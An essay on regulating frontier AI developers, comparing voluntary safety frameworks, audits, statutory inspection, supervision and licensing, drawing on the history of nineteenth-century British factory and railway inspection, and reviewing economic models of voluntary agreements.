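# From voluntary AI safety standards to statutory inspection of developers, and what funding leverage can do

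## Voluntary standards, audits, inspection and compulsion: the terms and the question

Under the lightest form of government oversight of dangerous industries, firms write their own safety rules and promise to follow them. Under the heaviest, officials can enter a firm's premises, copy its records, question its staff and stop its work, and a firm that refuses breaks the law. Moving from the first to the second takes enough political support to pass a law and a new inspectorate whose staff understand the work they inspect. Governments can also make inspection a condition of contracts and grants, but it is not obvious whether this brings a law closer or delays it.

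The question now arises for artificial intelligence, particularly for *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmark tests. They include companies that substantially extend an existing model as well as those that train one from scratch. They admit that this definition leaves out some systems that could be dangerous, such as a model trained only on biological data that does badly on general tests.

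Twelve companies had published a *safety framework* by December 2025. This is a document in which a developer lists the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and states what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All of them described safeguards for released models. Nine set thresholds, meaning levels of ability that call for stronger protection, and nine gave conditions for holding back a release. Eight gave conditions for halting development. The commonest worries were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. (Some of the companies have revised their documents since.)

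The companies set different thresholds for biological risk. In the versions METR compared, OpenAI's "High" level began where a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind defined its first level by how much additional harm, at severe scale, people with low to medium resources could be expected to cause. Microsoft used four grades and separately assessed how much a model helps someone with a doctorate in the field and someone with an ordinary science education. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, guidance from an industry body, recommends that a company explain why it chose its thresholds, but the company still chooses them. Brundage and colleagues complain that the frameworks often set a very high bar for unacceptable risk and describe the safeguards vaguely, which leaves an outsider with little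 to verify.

### The terms

A safety framework is one kind of *voluntary standard*, which is a safety practice that a firm adopts, alone or by joint pledge, without a legal duty to do so. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such frameworks, and four more joined later. A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment and perhaps losing some customers.

An *audit* is a check of a firm against stated criteria by an outside body, which the firm often hires and pays. It can be thorough. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover training processes, governance records and staff interviews, and an auditor whose contract grants broad access could easily see more than an official with weak statutory powers. An audit differs from an inspection in the source of the right to look. Usually the developer grants the auditor this right and can decline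 to renew it.

*Inspection* is a check by officials, or people acting for them, who have a legal right to enter, see records and question staff. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests AI models, works under agreements with the developers, as Tillipman (2026) describes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*. Government testing by invitation does not count as inspection here, however expert the testers are. A legislature can also grant a right to inspect without granting a right to stop anything.

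*Compulsion* is a legal duty to meet a standard, backed by penalties or by the power to stop an activity. It can exist without inspection, and inspection can exist without it, though people tend to conflate the two. A law can impose a duty that nobody checks until after an accident, and inspectors can have a right of entry but no standard to enforce.

Legal duties are often general. A statute might require developers to take reasonable care that their models do not help anyone make a biological weapon, without specifying how. A *code of practice* is a written set of methods for meeting such a duty that covers which tests to run, how many people to include, and who signs off the result. Codes vary widely in legal force. Some are advice. Under others, a firm that follows the code counts as having met its duty, while a firm that departs from it has to show that its own method was as good. A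 legislature can also make a code binding.

*Supervision* is continuous oversight that combines wide powers to gather information with discretion to act on it. Bank supervision is the usual model. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that supervision suits a field where regulators do not yet know which rules to write, because supervisors can learn first and then adjust.

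Under *licensing*, an activity may not begin without official approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this "approval regulation" and takes aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors as its models. Approval can be required before release or much earlier. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. Wills similarly wants to ban activities such as training above a set amount of computing power unless the developer accepts supervision. So the categories overlap, and a real regime usually mixes several of them. The table describes each in its simplest form.

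| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who pays the checker | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | The developer, or several together | The developer's own staff | The developer | Bad publicity, lost business |
| Audit | The developer, a standards body or a regulator | An outside firm or non-profit | Often the developer, sometimes a charity | A critical report |
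| Inspection | Legislature or regulator | Officials with a right of entry | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | Depends on the statute: a report, an order, a prosecution |
| Code of practice | A public body, often with industry's help | Whoever enforces the duty behind it | Depends on that duty | Anything from nothing to a breach of the law |
| Compulsion | Legislature or regulator | A regulator, or a court after harm | Usually taxpayers | A fine, or an order to stop |
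| Supervision | A regulator, partly case by case | Permanent official staff | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | Informal pressure first, then orders |
| Licensing | Legislature or regulator | The licensing office, beforehand | Taxpayers, or fees from applicants | No permission, or loss of it |

### One test result under different rules

Larkfield, an invented developer, has trained a new model and plans to release it in six weeks. In its safety framework, Larkfield promised to hold back any model that gives a person with undergraduate training in biology real help towards making a known pathogen. To test for this, it asks two groups of volunteers to plan a laboratory procedure, one with the model and one with only an internet connection. The group with the model does better, but the trial is small and the difference could be due to chance. Larkfield's safety team wants a second, larger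 trial, which would take two months.

If Larkfield is bound only by its own framework, the result goes to the safety team, the chief executive and perhaps the board. The company that wrote the threshold also decides whether an ambiguous result crosses it. Only management can delay the release. The government learns of the trial when everyone else does, from whatever summary Larkfield chooses to publish.

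Suppose instead that Larkfield has hired an outside auditor, who reads the trial data and can tell the board that the trial was too small. In the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, the full report would go to the board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Larkfield might lose an insurer or a hospital contract over a bad report, but the auditor cannot change the release date. Brundage and colleagues also note that developers now take part in outside evaluations by choice and hold much of the bargaining power over the terms, so an assessor who hopes to see the next model has a reason to go easy on this one.

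An inspector can gather evidence whether or not Larkfield wants to cooperate. She asks for the raw scores and the emails in which the safety team requested a second trial. She also interviews the biologist who ran the first trial, with no manager present. The government now knows that Larkfield's own staff disagreed about the release. But if the statute gives her only a right of entry, Larkfield can still release the model on the planned day.

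Suppose the law also requires developers to test properly before release, and a code of practice sets a minimum number of volunteers that Larkfield's trial did not meet. Larkfield can run the larger trial or try to prove that the small one was just as informative, but it no longer decides whether its own argument is good enough. A regulator with the power to stop a release can hold the model back during the dispute.

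A supervisor would probably have heard about all this earlier, through regular reports during development. Supervisors do not need a rule about numbers of volunteers. They can suggest a second trial over the telephone and order a delay if Larkfield ignores the suggestion. Wills also lists required changes to the system and, in extreme cases, loss of the licence. He concedes the price of this flexibility: a company may not know in advance what will satisfy the people watching it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, make the power to halt the dividing line between a supervisor and a mere evaluator, even one who sits inside the company with an employee's access. They would also have a pooled fund pay the supervisor, so that no laboratory pays the people who scrutinise it. (Three of these authors work on tools for the kind of decision review that they recommend,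 and they disclose it.)

A licence requirement changes what happens when the government does not act. Larkfield could otherwise release its model on schedule, but under licensing it has to wait for approval. When the licensing office is short of staff, that wait protects the public from dangerous models but also delays harmless ones.

### Paying for inspectors, and paying only those who pass

Public money can enter this story in two ways, and the phrase "funding inspection" covers both, which causes a good deal of muddle.

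If a parliament votes £40 million for an AI inspectorate, the money can pay for salaries, computers and secure rooms. But the inspectors still need either a statute or Larkfield's consent to enter Larkfield's premises.

Suppose a health ministry has a £40 million contract with Larkfield, under which it pays only while an outside examiner can read the company's biological test results. Larkfield opens its records because it wants the contract, so no statute is needed. This is *funding leverage*, the influence gained by making public money depend on the recipient's conduct. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats government purchasing as a source of such influence, because suppliers adapt to the buyer's standards to win lucrative contracts. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health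 and defence.

Tillipman, a specialist in US procurement law, distinguishes such conditions that set a pass-or-fail minimum from those that only improve a bidder's score. She thinks the softer kind is often more powerful at first, because firms change their behaviour before anyone has announced a requirement. A condition requires very little if the ministry accepts *self-attestation*, a firm's own signed statement that it complies, because nobody outside the firm has checked whether the statement is true.

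Funding gives the ministry only limited leverage if Larkfield fails. The ministry can keep its £40 million and perhaps bar Larkfield from bidding again, but it can't order Larkfield to fix the problem, as an inspector with statutory powers could. Larkfield may still release the model to all its other customers, and a developer with enough private revenue may decide that the contract isn't worth the trouble.

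One programme can use money in both ways. A central government might pay for school inspectors and also withhold a school's grant until the inspectors are satisfied. If the schools then improve, it is hard to tell whether the inspections or the threat to the grant caused the improvement, which matters to anyone who wants to copy only one of them.

### Two hypotheses about conditions on money

A government that cannot yet pass an inspection law, or does not want to, can attach safety conditions to its contracts instead. One hypothesis is that these conditions make a later inspection law easier to write and pass. Officials who enforce them would learn how to read a trial like Larkfield's. Records would accumulate in a form that allows comparison between companies, giving legislators evidence to use when they draft a statute. Support for a law may also grow, because a company that already bears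 the cost of inspection has good reason to want its rivals to bear it too.

Rosenbacke and colleagues hold a version of this view. They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business with developers, and they want legislatures to raise similar questions when they set budgets for government AI programmes. They argue that contracts build expertise and expectations while the law is being written, but say explicitly that contracts will not restrain an unwilling developer and cannot replace a statute. The paper argues for what should happen and does not measure whether contracts lead to laws.

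Tillipman comes closer to a mechanism. She describes a recurring sequence in US procurement: the government issues a framework as policy, following it becomes a practical requirement for selling to the government, and eventually a statute or purchasing regulation makes it formal. This offers the first hypothesis limited support, because a developer that sells nothing to the government, directly or through another supplier, can still ignore a purchasing rule after it becomes law.

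The rival hypothesis is that funding conditions reduce the pressure for a statute. Once ministers can point to inspection clauses in their contracts, they appear to be dealing with the problem, and a bill that would bind every developer seems less urgent. Tillipman herself observes that agreeing to a voluntary regime gives companies their best argument against a mandatory one.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about firms' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation. In a 2019 article for Stanford's Graduate School of Business, Malhotra explained that a firm might do more than the law requires to signal that the industry is handling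 the problem and that onerous rules are unnecessary.

These experiments concerned programmes that firms joined voluntarily. People might react differently to a condition imposed by a ministry, perhaps taking it as proof that the government takes the danger seriously and ought to go further, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Malhotra and colleagues saw the effect only when nearly all the companies in an industry had joined. That would be rare in an industry of thousands of firms, but only a few companies train frontier models, and a handful of government contracts could cover most of them. If the finding carries over at all, funding conditions would reduce support for a law most when they covered almost every company, while partial coverage would leave an obvious gap for legislators to close.

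A loss of pressure would matter less if contracts worked as well as a statute. Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that they do not, because they bind only the parties who signed them and lack the public deliberation and staying power of legislation. She is writing about what armed forces may do with AI, not how developers test it, but her point about who is bound applies to Larkfield too.

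The two hypotheses can both be true, since the same contract clause could produce trained inspectors and convince parliament that they need no statutory powers. But the hypotheses predict different historical records. If funding conditions prepare the way for legislation, statutes should tend to follow them and adopt their staff, forms and standards. If they reduce the pressure for legislation, they should persist for years while bills fail, with opponents arguing that the existing arrangements are enough. A statute that follows a funding condition is weak evidence by itself that the condition led to it, because a government keen enough to attach the condition may have been going to legislate anyway.

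## How Britain came to inspect factories and railways

In the nineteenth century, Britain appointed inspectors for emigrant ships, textile mills and railways without offering the owners public money, whereas schools and police forces got inspectors along with government grants. The first three cases show how a state can come to inspect an industry without funding leverage, and how long that can take.

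The Cambridge historian MacDonagh (1958), who had studied emigration, gave the best-known general explanation in *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*. He proposed that the United Kingdom went through a revolution in how it was governed. He admitted that this revolution was smaller than the industrial and agrarian ones, and that historians had hardly begun to use the term.

### A model built on emigrant ships

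Corrigan's doctoral thesis, *State Formation and Moral Regulation in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1977), covers the whole debate and sets out the model in five steps. The process starts when somebody exposes a social evil. People demand a ban, the trade resists, and Parliament passes a law that does little but sets a precedent. Further exposures show that the law is failing, so Parliament makes prosecution quicker and appoints special officers to enforce it.

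These officers then gather far better information about the problem than anyone had before. They support calls to consolidate the law and put a central body in charge. With experience, they also see that Parliament defined the problem too narrowly. By the end they are experts with discretionary powers, and the government has a permanent role in an area it once left alone.

MacDonagh thought hardly anyone planned this. In a phrase Corrigan quotes, most of the changes were "natural answers to concrete day-to-day problems". Some of the pressure for change came from the general humanitarian feeling of the age, and much of the rest came from the officers.

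Appointing officers to prevent harm was a bigger departure from the common law than it may now seem. MacDonagh cites the legal writer J. Willis, who observed that the common law "waits for you to commit the sin and then pounces". An officer could act before any harm was done, for example by examining a ship before it sailed.

The model came from the Passenger Acts, which regulated ships carrying emigrants. The first, in 1803, limited the number of passengers according to the size of the ship and set how much food it had to carry. Customs officers were supposed to enforce this on top of their ordinary work, but they had some reason not to. A witness questioned about the Irish trade estimated that the cost per passenger differed by about 12s. 6d. between two versions of the law, when the poorest travellers could get from Belfast to Quebec for about 50s. if they brought their own food. He explained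 that the customs officers had seen that enforcing the rules on provisions would almost stop emigration.

Parliament repealed the whole code in 1827, then passed a milder Act the next year after ships had landed large numbers of sick passengers in British North America. In 1833 the government posted a naval officer to Liverpool to look after emigrants, and it soon posted officers to other ports. From 1840 these officers answered to a central body, the Colonial Land and Emigration Commission. The commission's official duties included administering the Passenger Acts and proposing and drafting amendments, so the people who saw the law fail also wrote the next version. New Acts followed in 1842, 1847, 1848, 1849, 1852 and 1855. One of the mid-century Acts forbade a ship to leave unless the emigration officer was satisfied that it had a full crew, the kind of personal judgement that comes at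 the end of the process in the model.

All this drew little public attention, and most people in Britain had probably never heard of the commission. The commission also achieved less than a list of statutes suggests. Corrigan complains that MacDonagh's own accounts repeatedly end by admitting that a reform never became law, or that it became law and did not work. His main example is the crisis of 1847, when famine drove huge numbers of people out of Ireland in terrible conditions. The emigration service had been growing for fourteen years by then, and the suffering continued afterwards. The model explains why a government acquires more officials and rules, but it does not explain why voyages became safer.

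### The mills: four inspectors and a second Act

Parliament passed several laws to protect factory children before anyone could enforce them. An Act of 1802 limited the hours of apprentices in cotton and woollen mills and relied on local magistrates to appoint visitors, but many never did. An Act of 1819 kept children under nine out of cotton mills and limited older children to twelve hours a day. It created no inspectors, so a prosecution depended on someone in a mill town being willing to inform against an employer.

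The Act of 1833 appointed four government-paid inspectors to cover roughly 3,000 textile mills. They could enter a mill whenever it was working, question people on oath, make regulations with the force of law, and try offenders themselves as magistrates. Their assistants could not enter the workrooms without the owner's consent. With only four inspectors for the whole country, most mills would see an assistant far more often than an inspector.

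The inspectors reported regularly to the Home Secretary, and their reports soon revealed defects in the Act. The law allowed different hours at different ages, but England had no civil registration of births until 1837, so a surgeon had to certify that a child looked old enough. Any surgeon could do this, and a family that needed the wages and an employer who needed the labour could both gain from a certificate that overstated the child's age. Employers also worked children in relays, and an inspector who arrived in the late afternoon had no good way to tell when a particular child had started. The Act also didn't cover dangerous machinery.

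The inspectors gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in 1840 and produced special reports on accidents the following year. The Act of 1844 dealt with many of their complaints. It let inspectors choose the certifying surgeons and gave their assistants the right to enter workrooms. It also put younger children on half days, which were easier to check than relays, and required owners to fence dangerous machinery. The inspectors' experience plainly shaped this second law, much as the model predicts.

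But the same Act took away the inspectors' power to make regulations and try cases. Parliament improved the law they enforced but reduced their discretion, whereas in the model, officials gain discretion as they gain expertise.

The model also leaves out some of the people who wanted inspectors. The historian David Roberts, whose work Corrigan summarises, found that inspection was already a common idea and that the larger manufacturers favoured it. This makes commercial sense, because a big mill that already kept shorter hours lost business to smaller mills that did not, and only an inspector could make the rules apply to both. Party loyalty did not settle the matter in Parliament either. William Aydelotte analysed 114 Commons votes between 1841 and 1847 and found that the parties generally held together, but that factory legislation was one of the exceptions.

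### The railways: forty-nine years of advice

Britain inspected railways long before it had enforceable standards for running trains. The Railway Act of 1840 allowed the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for commerce, to send inspectors to examine new lines. From 1842 the Board could postpone the opening of a line that its inspector thought unsafe. But once a line opened, the company could largely run its trains as it liked.

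The inspectors were army engineers who spent much of their time on accidents. After a collision, one of them would visit the site, question the crew and the signalmen, and write a report, which the Board published. These inquiries had no proper legal basis until a statute of 1871. The inspectors repeated the same few recommendations in their reports, and three of these mattered most.

*Block signalling* keeps trains apart by distance. The company divides its line into sections and lets no train into a section until the one before has left it. Many companies instead sent the next train off after a set number of minutes, which doesn't keep the trains apart if the first one breaks down out of sight.

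*Interlocking* connects the levers that work the points and the signals, so a signalman cannot clear a signal for a route that conflicts with another.

*Continuous brakes* act on every carriage, and the driver can apply them all from the engine. The inspectors came to insist on an automatic version. In the simple vacuum brake, the driver put the brakes on by sucking air out of a pipe running along the train, so if the pipe broke or the train came apart, the brakes came off. In the automatic version, the vacuum, or compressed air in some systems, held the brakes off, so a break in the pipe stopped the train.

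The Board had no power to order any of this on existing lines, but it could embarrass the companies. Acts of 1873 and 1878 required them to send in returns on their signalling and brakes, and Parliament published the returns. An inspector reporting on a crash at Wennington Junction in 1880 was clearly fed up with the results. He wrote that the Board had told every company to fit more brake power more than twenty years before, and that most of the principal companies had resisted a measure the Board "had no legal power to enforce". The latest returns showed that some of them were still doing nothing.

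This advice had little effect on the Great Northern Railway of Ireland. In 1878 one of its trains split in two and the parts collided. The inspector, Major-General Hutchinson, told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented the accident. The company's secretary replied that the company was only trying out the simple vacuum brake and had not yet decided what to adopt. Eleven years later the company was still using that brake.

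### Armagh

On 12 June 1889, about 940 people set off by train from Armagh on a Sunday school outing to the seaside. The driver, who had never driven the route before, had objected that the train had fifteen vehicles when his instructions said thirteen. The engine stalled on a long climb, about 200 yards short of the top. The railway company's chief clerk, who was travelling with the party, decided to take the front five vehicles on to the next station and come back for the other ten.

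Uncoupling the train released the vacuum brake on the rear portion. Only a handbrake in the last van and some stones the guards had put under the wheels kept ten vehicles full of passengers from rolling down the hill. When the driver tried to start the front portion, it slipped back a foot or so and bumped the rear vehicles, and their wheels crushed the stones and they rolled away.

The line had no block signalling. Staff at Armagh had waited the prescribed twenty minutes and then sent the next train up the same track. The runaway carriages hit it at about 40 miles an hour. Eighty people died and 260 were injured. Railway staff had locked the compartment doors before departure, although the Board had been advising companies against this since a fire at Versailles in 1842.

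Hutchinson investigated this accident too, and blamed people as well as equipment. A similar handbrake held ten carriages when he tested it on the same hill, so either the guard had not applied his properly or a passenger had tampered with it. Hutchinson gave the guard the benefit of the doubt. The chief clerk had broken the company's rules, and could have waited for the next train to push his up the last stretch. But Hutchinson concluded that an automatic brake would in all probability have prevented the disaster despite these mistakes.

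An inquest jury found six railway employees culpably negligent, but no one was convicted. The chief clerk was tried twice. The first jury could not agree and the second acquitted him, and the prosecution then dropped the remaining cases. Newspapers reported no finding against the senior managers, who had kept the simple brake in service for eleven years after Hutchinson's warning.

### What persuasion had achieved by 1889

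Questions in Parliament after the accident revealed how widely each part of the kingdom had adopted continuous brakes. In England, 18 per cent of passenger vehicles had no continuous brake and another 22 per cent had one that was not automatic, so about 60 per cent had the automatic kind the Board wanted. In Scotland, 40 per cent had no continuous brake. In all of Ireland, one engine and six vehicles had an automatic continuous brake.

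Signalling on the Great Northern of Ireland was no better, as the company used the block system on 23 of its 518 miles, or about 4 per cent. That figure can't be generalised to the rest of the kingdom, because the busiest English main lines had adopted block signalling and interlocking well before 1889. For them, the new law mostly required what they were already doing.

During about three decades of advice, published reports and public returns, English companies re-equipped more than half of their passenger stock with better brakes. Anyone who dismisses voluntary standards should account for that progress, though it is hard to say how much of it the inspectors caused. Busy English companies also had other reasons to want better brakes, because collisions wrecked expensive trains and led to claims for compensation. The near-total failure in Ireland is easier to interpret, because Irish companies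 received the same advice. The officer who would later investigate Armagh had even advised one of them in person about its own accident.

Any member of Parliament could also see from the returns which companies were holding out. Adoption this patchy was unlikely to weaken support for a law in the way that Malhotra and colleagues found near-universal programmes did.

### Seventy-nine days

Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the minister in charge of the Board of Trade, told Parliament that he would bring in a bill on automatic brakes if Hutchinson's report found that such brakes would have prevented the collision. The report found this, but the government was short of parliamentary time and had promised to introduce nothing else controversial that session.

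The government's first bill went beyond passenger safety. Among other things, it required better couplings, so that men joining goods wagons in the yards would no longer have to step between them. These provisions were contentious enough to threaten the rest of the bill, so the government withdrew it and went ahead without them. Some Liberal members thought the result did too little for railway workers, and they had a case. In March 1888, the Great Northern of Ireland's 208 drivers and firemen worked a total of 693 days of fourteen hours or more.

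Another Liberal, the industrialist John Brunner, opposed the whole approach. He was happy for Parliament and the press to put pressure on railway managers, but he thought passengers would be safer in the long run if the people who best understood brakes and couplings chose the equipment, rather than officials. A version of this serious argument comes up whenever a legislature considers fixing a technical standard in law. But in this case those experts had been choosing the brakes for decades, and the Irish figures showed that some had chosen badly.

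The Regulation of Railways Act became law on 30 August 1889, seventy-nine days after the Armagh collision. It authorised the Board of Trade to order block signalling, interlocking and automatic continuous brakes on passenger lines, and to set a deadline for each company. The railway historian Jack Simmons wrote that the companies complied "with an ill grace and some shuffling", and that serious accidents from inadequate braking then ceased in Britain. The Act very likely made some difference, because automatic brakes directly address the failure that killed people at Armagh. But other things about railways were improving too, so comparing accidents before and after the Act may overstate its effect.

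At Armagh, an automatic brake would have held the carriages, and block signalling would have kept the second train off the hill. Interlocking, the third device, prevents conflicts between points and signals, which played no part in the accident. It was included in the Act because the inspectors had been asking for all three devices for years. The disaster prompted Parliament to act, but most of what it enacted came from the inspectors' earlier recommendations.

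### What the critics said

In *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, Parris (1960) replied to an article MacDonagh had published two years earlier. Parris had recently written a thesis on how the government regulated railways between 1840 and 1867. Corrigan reports that he accepted MacDonagh's model for emigrant ships but rejected it for ten other branches of administration.

Parris's main complaint was that MacDonagh gave too little credit to Jeremy Bentham and his followers, the Utilitarians. They judged laws by whether they increased general happiness, and had worked out schemes of inspection long before most of these inspectors existed. MacDonagh thought that they had, if anything, got in the way. Parris called him "blind to the unconscious influence of ideas", and singled out the three people who had first suggested emigration officers between 1831 and 1833. An official who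 had never read Bentham could still have picked up from the people around him the assumption that a social problem calls for an inspector. Parris proposed instead that the Utilitarian outlook dominated from about 1830 and produced both more free trade and more state intervention. He agreed with MacDonagh on one important point, that officers, once appointed, took a leading role in making new law and enlarging their own powers.

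The history of factory inspection gives some support to the view that Bentham's ideas shaped it. Edwin Chadwick, who had been Bentham's secretary, sat on the royal commission whose work led to the Act of 1833, and the Act's inspectors were in part the result of deliberate design. Roberts argued, however, that Victorian reformers would probably have invented factory Acts with central inspectors even if Bentham had never written. The dispute has never really been settled, because there is no way to test what would have happened without him.

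Jenifer Hart agreed that MacDonagh was right about the ships, but she was less polite. In a 1965 article she accused MacDonagh, Roberts and others of what she called a Tory interpretation of history, in which "blind forces" bring about reform and people need only wait for it. Gowan, in *The Origins of the Administrative Elite*, calls the attack vitriolic. Hart joked that these historians would have everyone drifting along in an "Oakeshottian boat", after the conservative philosopher Michael Oakeshott. The joke had some basis, since MacDonagh's article cites Oakeshott in its last footnote.

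Hart's best point, as Corrigan summarises it, is an objection to the idea that Parliament acts once an evil becomes intolerable. People disagree about what they can tolerate, so someone has to persuade them that twelve hours in a mill is too long for a ten-year-old, and the persuaders have beliefs, allies and opponents. If "intolerable" just means "bad enough that Parliament acted", the explanation is circular.

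Other historians gave politics a larger role. Valerie Cromwell pointed out that every administrative change, whoever had thought of it, needed the approval of the political system of the day. Gillian Sutherland stressed that reforming civil servants could achieve nothing without their ministers' backing. William Lubenow found steady opposition to central control throughout the early Victorian reforms, which helps explain why so many were cautious changes to existing institutions. The railways are a good example of the politics that gets too little weight in the model. Companies resisted for decades, and although the inspectors already had all the expertise they needed, the ordinary working of the Board of Trade did not turn that expertise into power.

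The model has some independent support. Royston Lambert studied public vaccination and found that the central health department's powers and organisation kept growing between 1855 and 1871, a period in which other historians had assumed that state action on health was stagnating. Corrigan objects that Lambert generalised from rather special years. More broadly, he argues that both camps focus on officials and ideas but neglect class, and so miss whose interests the new state agencies served.

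### Using the model to forecast

MacDonagh claimed less for his model than some of his readers have. According to Corrigan, he limited it to the years from 1825 to 1875 and said that it did not match the growth of any particular department in detail. The Armagh rail disaster of 1889 falls outside that period.

Within its limits, the model predicts the content of laws fairly well. Officials who see an industry from the inside find out where the existing law fails, and Parliament is likely to use their findings when it legislates again, as it did with ships, mills and railways. The model is also right that a first statute tends to be weak, and that a weak statute can still matter because it makes the next one easier to ask for. A similar forecast for AI developers would be reasonable, but three British industries are a small sample, and historians mostly study the cases where inspectors eventually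 got their powers.

Britain was slow to establish inspection and give inspectors adequate powers. The first emigration officers came about thirty years after the first Passenger Act, and the first factory inspectors came about thirty years after the first factory Act. Railway inspectors waited forty-nine years for power over working lines. Parliament also sometimes reversed course, as when it scrapped the Passenger Acts in 1827 and cut the factory inspectors' discretion in 1844.

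The model also cannot predict which disaster will lead to a law. In August 1868, runaway goods wagons carrying paraffin rolled into the path of the Irish Mail at Abergele, in north Wales, and the resulting fire killed 33 people. It was Great Britain's worst railway accident up to that time. The Board of Trade severely criticised the railway company, but Parliament did not make automatic brakes compulsory until twenty-one years later.

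Armagh killed more people, but other things had also changed. By 1889 the remedy was a tested device that most English carriages already had, so requiring it would cost many of the larger companies relatively little. The inspector could name the device and connect its absence to the deaths, and a minister had already committed himself to acting on such a finding. Corrigan notes that the Parliaments of the time passed interventionist measures most easily in an emergency, or when the measures looked merely technical. Once the government had dropped the provision on couplings, the railway bill of 1889 met both conditions.

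## Why voluntary schemes hold, fail or give way to law

The Irish railway companies could ignore the Board of Trade's advice about brakes, presumably because they did not expect Parliament to back it with a law. A company that does expect a law may join a voluntary scheme if doing so would cost less than the statute. Environmental economists have modelled this choice since the 1990s, and most of their reasoning applies to AI developers.

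### What a threat is worth

The standard model comes from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator offers a firm an agreement, and if the firm refuses, the legislature may or may not pass a statute. Call the cost of the agreement to the firm V, the cost of the statute L, and the chance of a statute q. In the simplest version, the firm accepts when

V ≤ q × L

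Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, faces a proposed law that would cost it £50 million a year in larger trials, paperwork and delayed releases. It thinks the law has a 40 per cent chance of passing, so refusing a voluntary agreement costs it £20 million on average. Larkfield will therefore join a scheme only if it costs less than that. If an election cuts the chance of a law to 10 per cent, the most it will accept falls to £5 million. The government can now get only a much smaller safety programme from Larkfield, even though its models are as dangerous as before.

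Segerson and Miceli reached the same conclusion in general form in their 1997 working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*. A higher chance of legislation generally produces a stronger agreement, and if the chance is high enough, the agreement can be the best possible for society, though this is not guaranteed.

The formula assumes that signing removes any chance of a law. If signing only cuts that chance from 40 to 15 per cent, the scheme saves Larkfield an expected 25 per cent of £50 million, or £12.5 million, which is the most it will pay for the scheme. Parliaments find it hard to promise never to legislate, so a sensible company will discount any such promise.

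The formula also leaves out customers and courts, which Segerson (1998) adds in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*. In her version, a firm may improve safety without the threat of a law if buyers reward it or if victims can make it pay damages. But buyers can't reward what they can't see, and she notes that for some goods customers learn nothing about safety even after many purchases. Pesticide residue is the kind of risk she means. Catastrophic risk from AI looks similar, because a company that pays for a model soon finds out whether it writes good code, but never whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen. Most of the people harmed would not be customers anyway. Segerson says the same of pollution, and concludes that in such cases firms act mainly because of subsidies or the threat of a law. She adds that the government has to be prepared to carry out the threat.

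One of her results is encouraging for voluntary schemes, but it depends on the assumption that voluntary measures protect people as well as the law would. If a statute is certain to follow a refusal, the firm always volunteers, because it gains some goodwill and can choose the cheapest way to meet the standard. The assumption rules out a firm offering weaker measures to avoid a statute, which a real company will certainly try to do.

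### Buying off the threat

Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, drop that assumption and let the firm move first. In their model, the regulator has to work to get a law through the legislature, for example by collecting evidence and giving up other policies, and it works harder when the law would achieve more. If the firm improves a little on its own, the law would achieve less, so the regulator makes less effort and q falls.

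Suppose Larkfield spends £4 million on safety before anyone negotiates with it. It picks the cheap and effective measures, which give the public half the benefit of the law. If the chance of a law also halves, to 20 per cent, then without an agreement Larkfield faces a one-in-five chance of paying £50 million and a four-in-five chance of continuing to spend £4 million. Its expected cost is £13.2 million, so that is the most it will now accept in a negotiation, down from £20 million.

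Fleckinger and Glachant find that this kind of head start leaves society worse off if a negotiated agreement follows, but better off if the regulator's only option is a law. The result disappears when the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not how likely it is, and they report that a model by Lyon and Maxwell, in which the government subsidises the agreement, reaches the opposite conclusion. So the theory shows that a decent voluntary programme *can* weaken the push for a statute, for reasons unrelated to public opinion. In their experiments, Malhotra and colleagues found a similar effect on people's attitudes.

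Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may turn to weak voluntary programmes when political opposition has already made stronger policy impossible, so these programmes would not be what prevented it. Glachant (2004) considers an agreement that no court will enforce, in a setting where polluters lobby the legislature. Such an agreement never reaches the best outcome, but it is sometimes better than the law that the lobbyists would have allowed.

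### When a rival stays out

Schemes with several firms have another problem. A law usually threatens the whole industry, so if enough firms behave well to prevent it, the others benefit without contributing. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16, and will tax both firms at $4 a unit if they miss the target. Firms that join the scheme share the cuts between them. The table gives each firm's profit after any tax.

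| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | A 96, B 96 | A 84, B 100 |
| **A stays out** | A 100, B 84 | A 64, B 64 |

If B joins, A does better by staying out (100 against 96). If B stays out, A does better by joining (84 against 64), because cutting pollution for both of them costs less than the tax. So one firm joins, the other free-rides, and the industry meets its target. The scheme survives, but it cuts pollution at a higher total cost than the tax would.

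A voluntary scheme becomes more fragile as its target gets stricter. With a target of 12 units, a firm that joins alone earns 36, the same as it would earn under the tax, so it has no reason to join.

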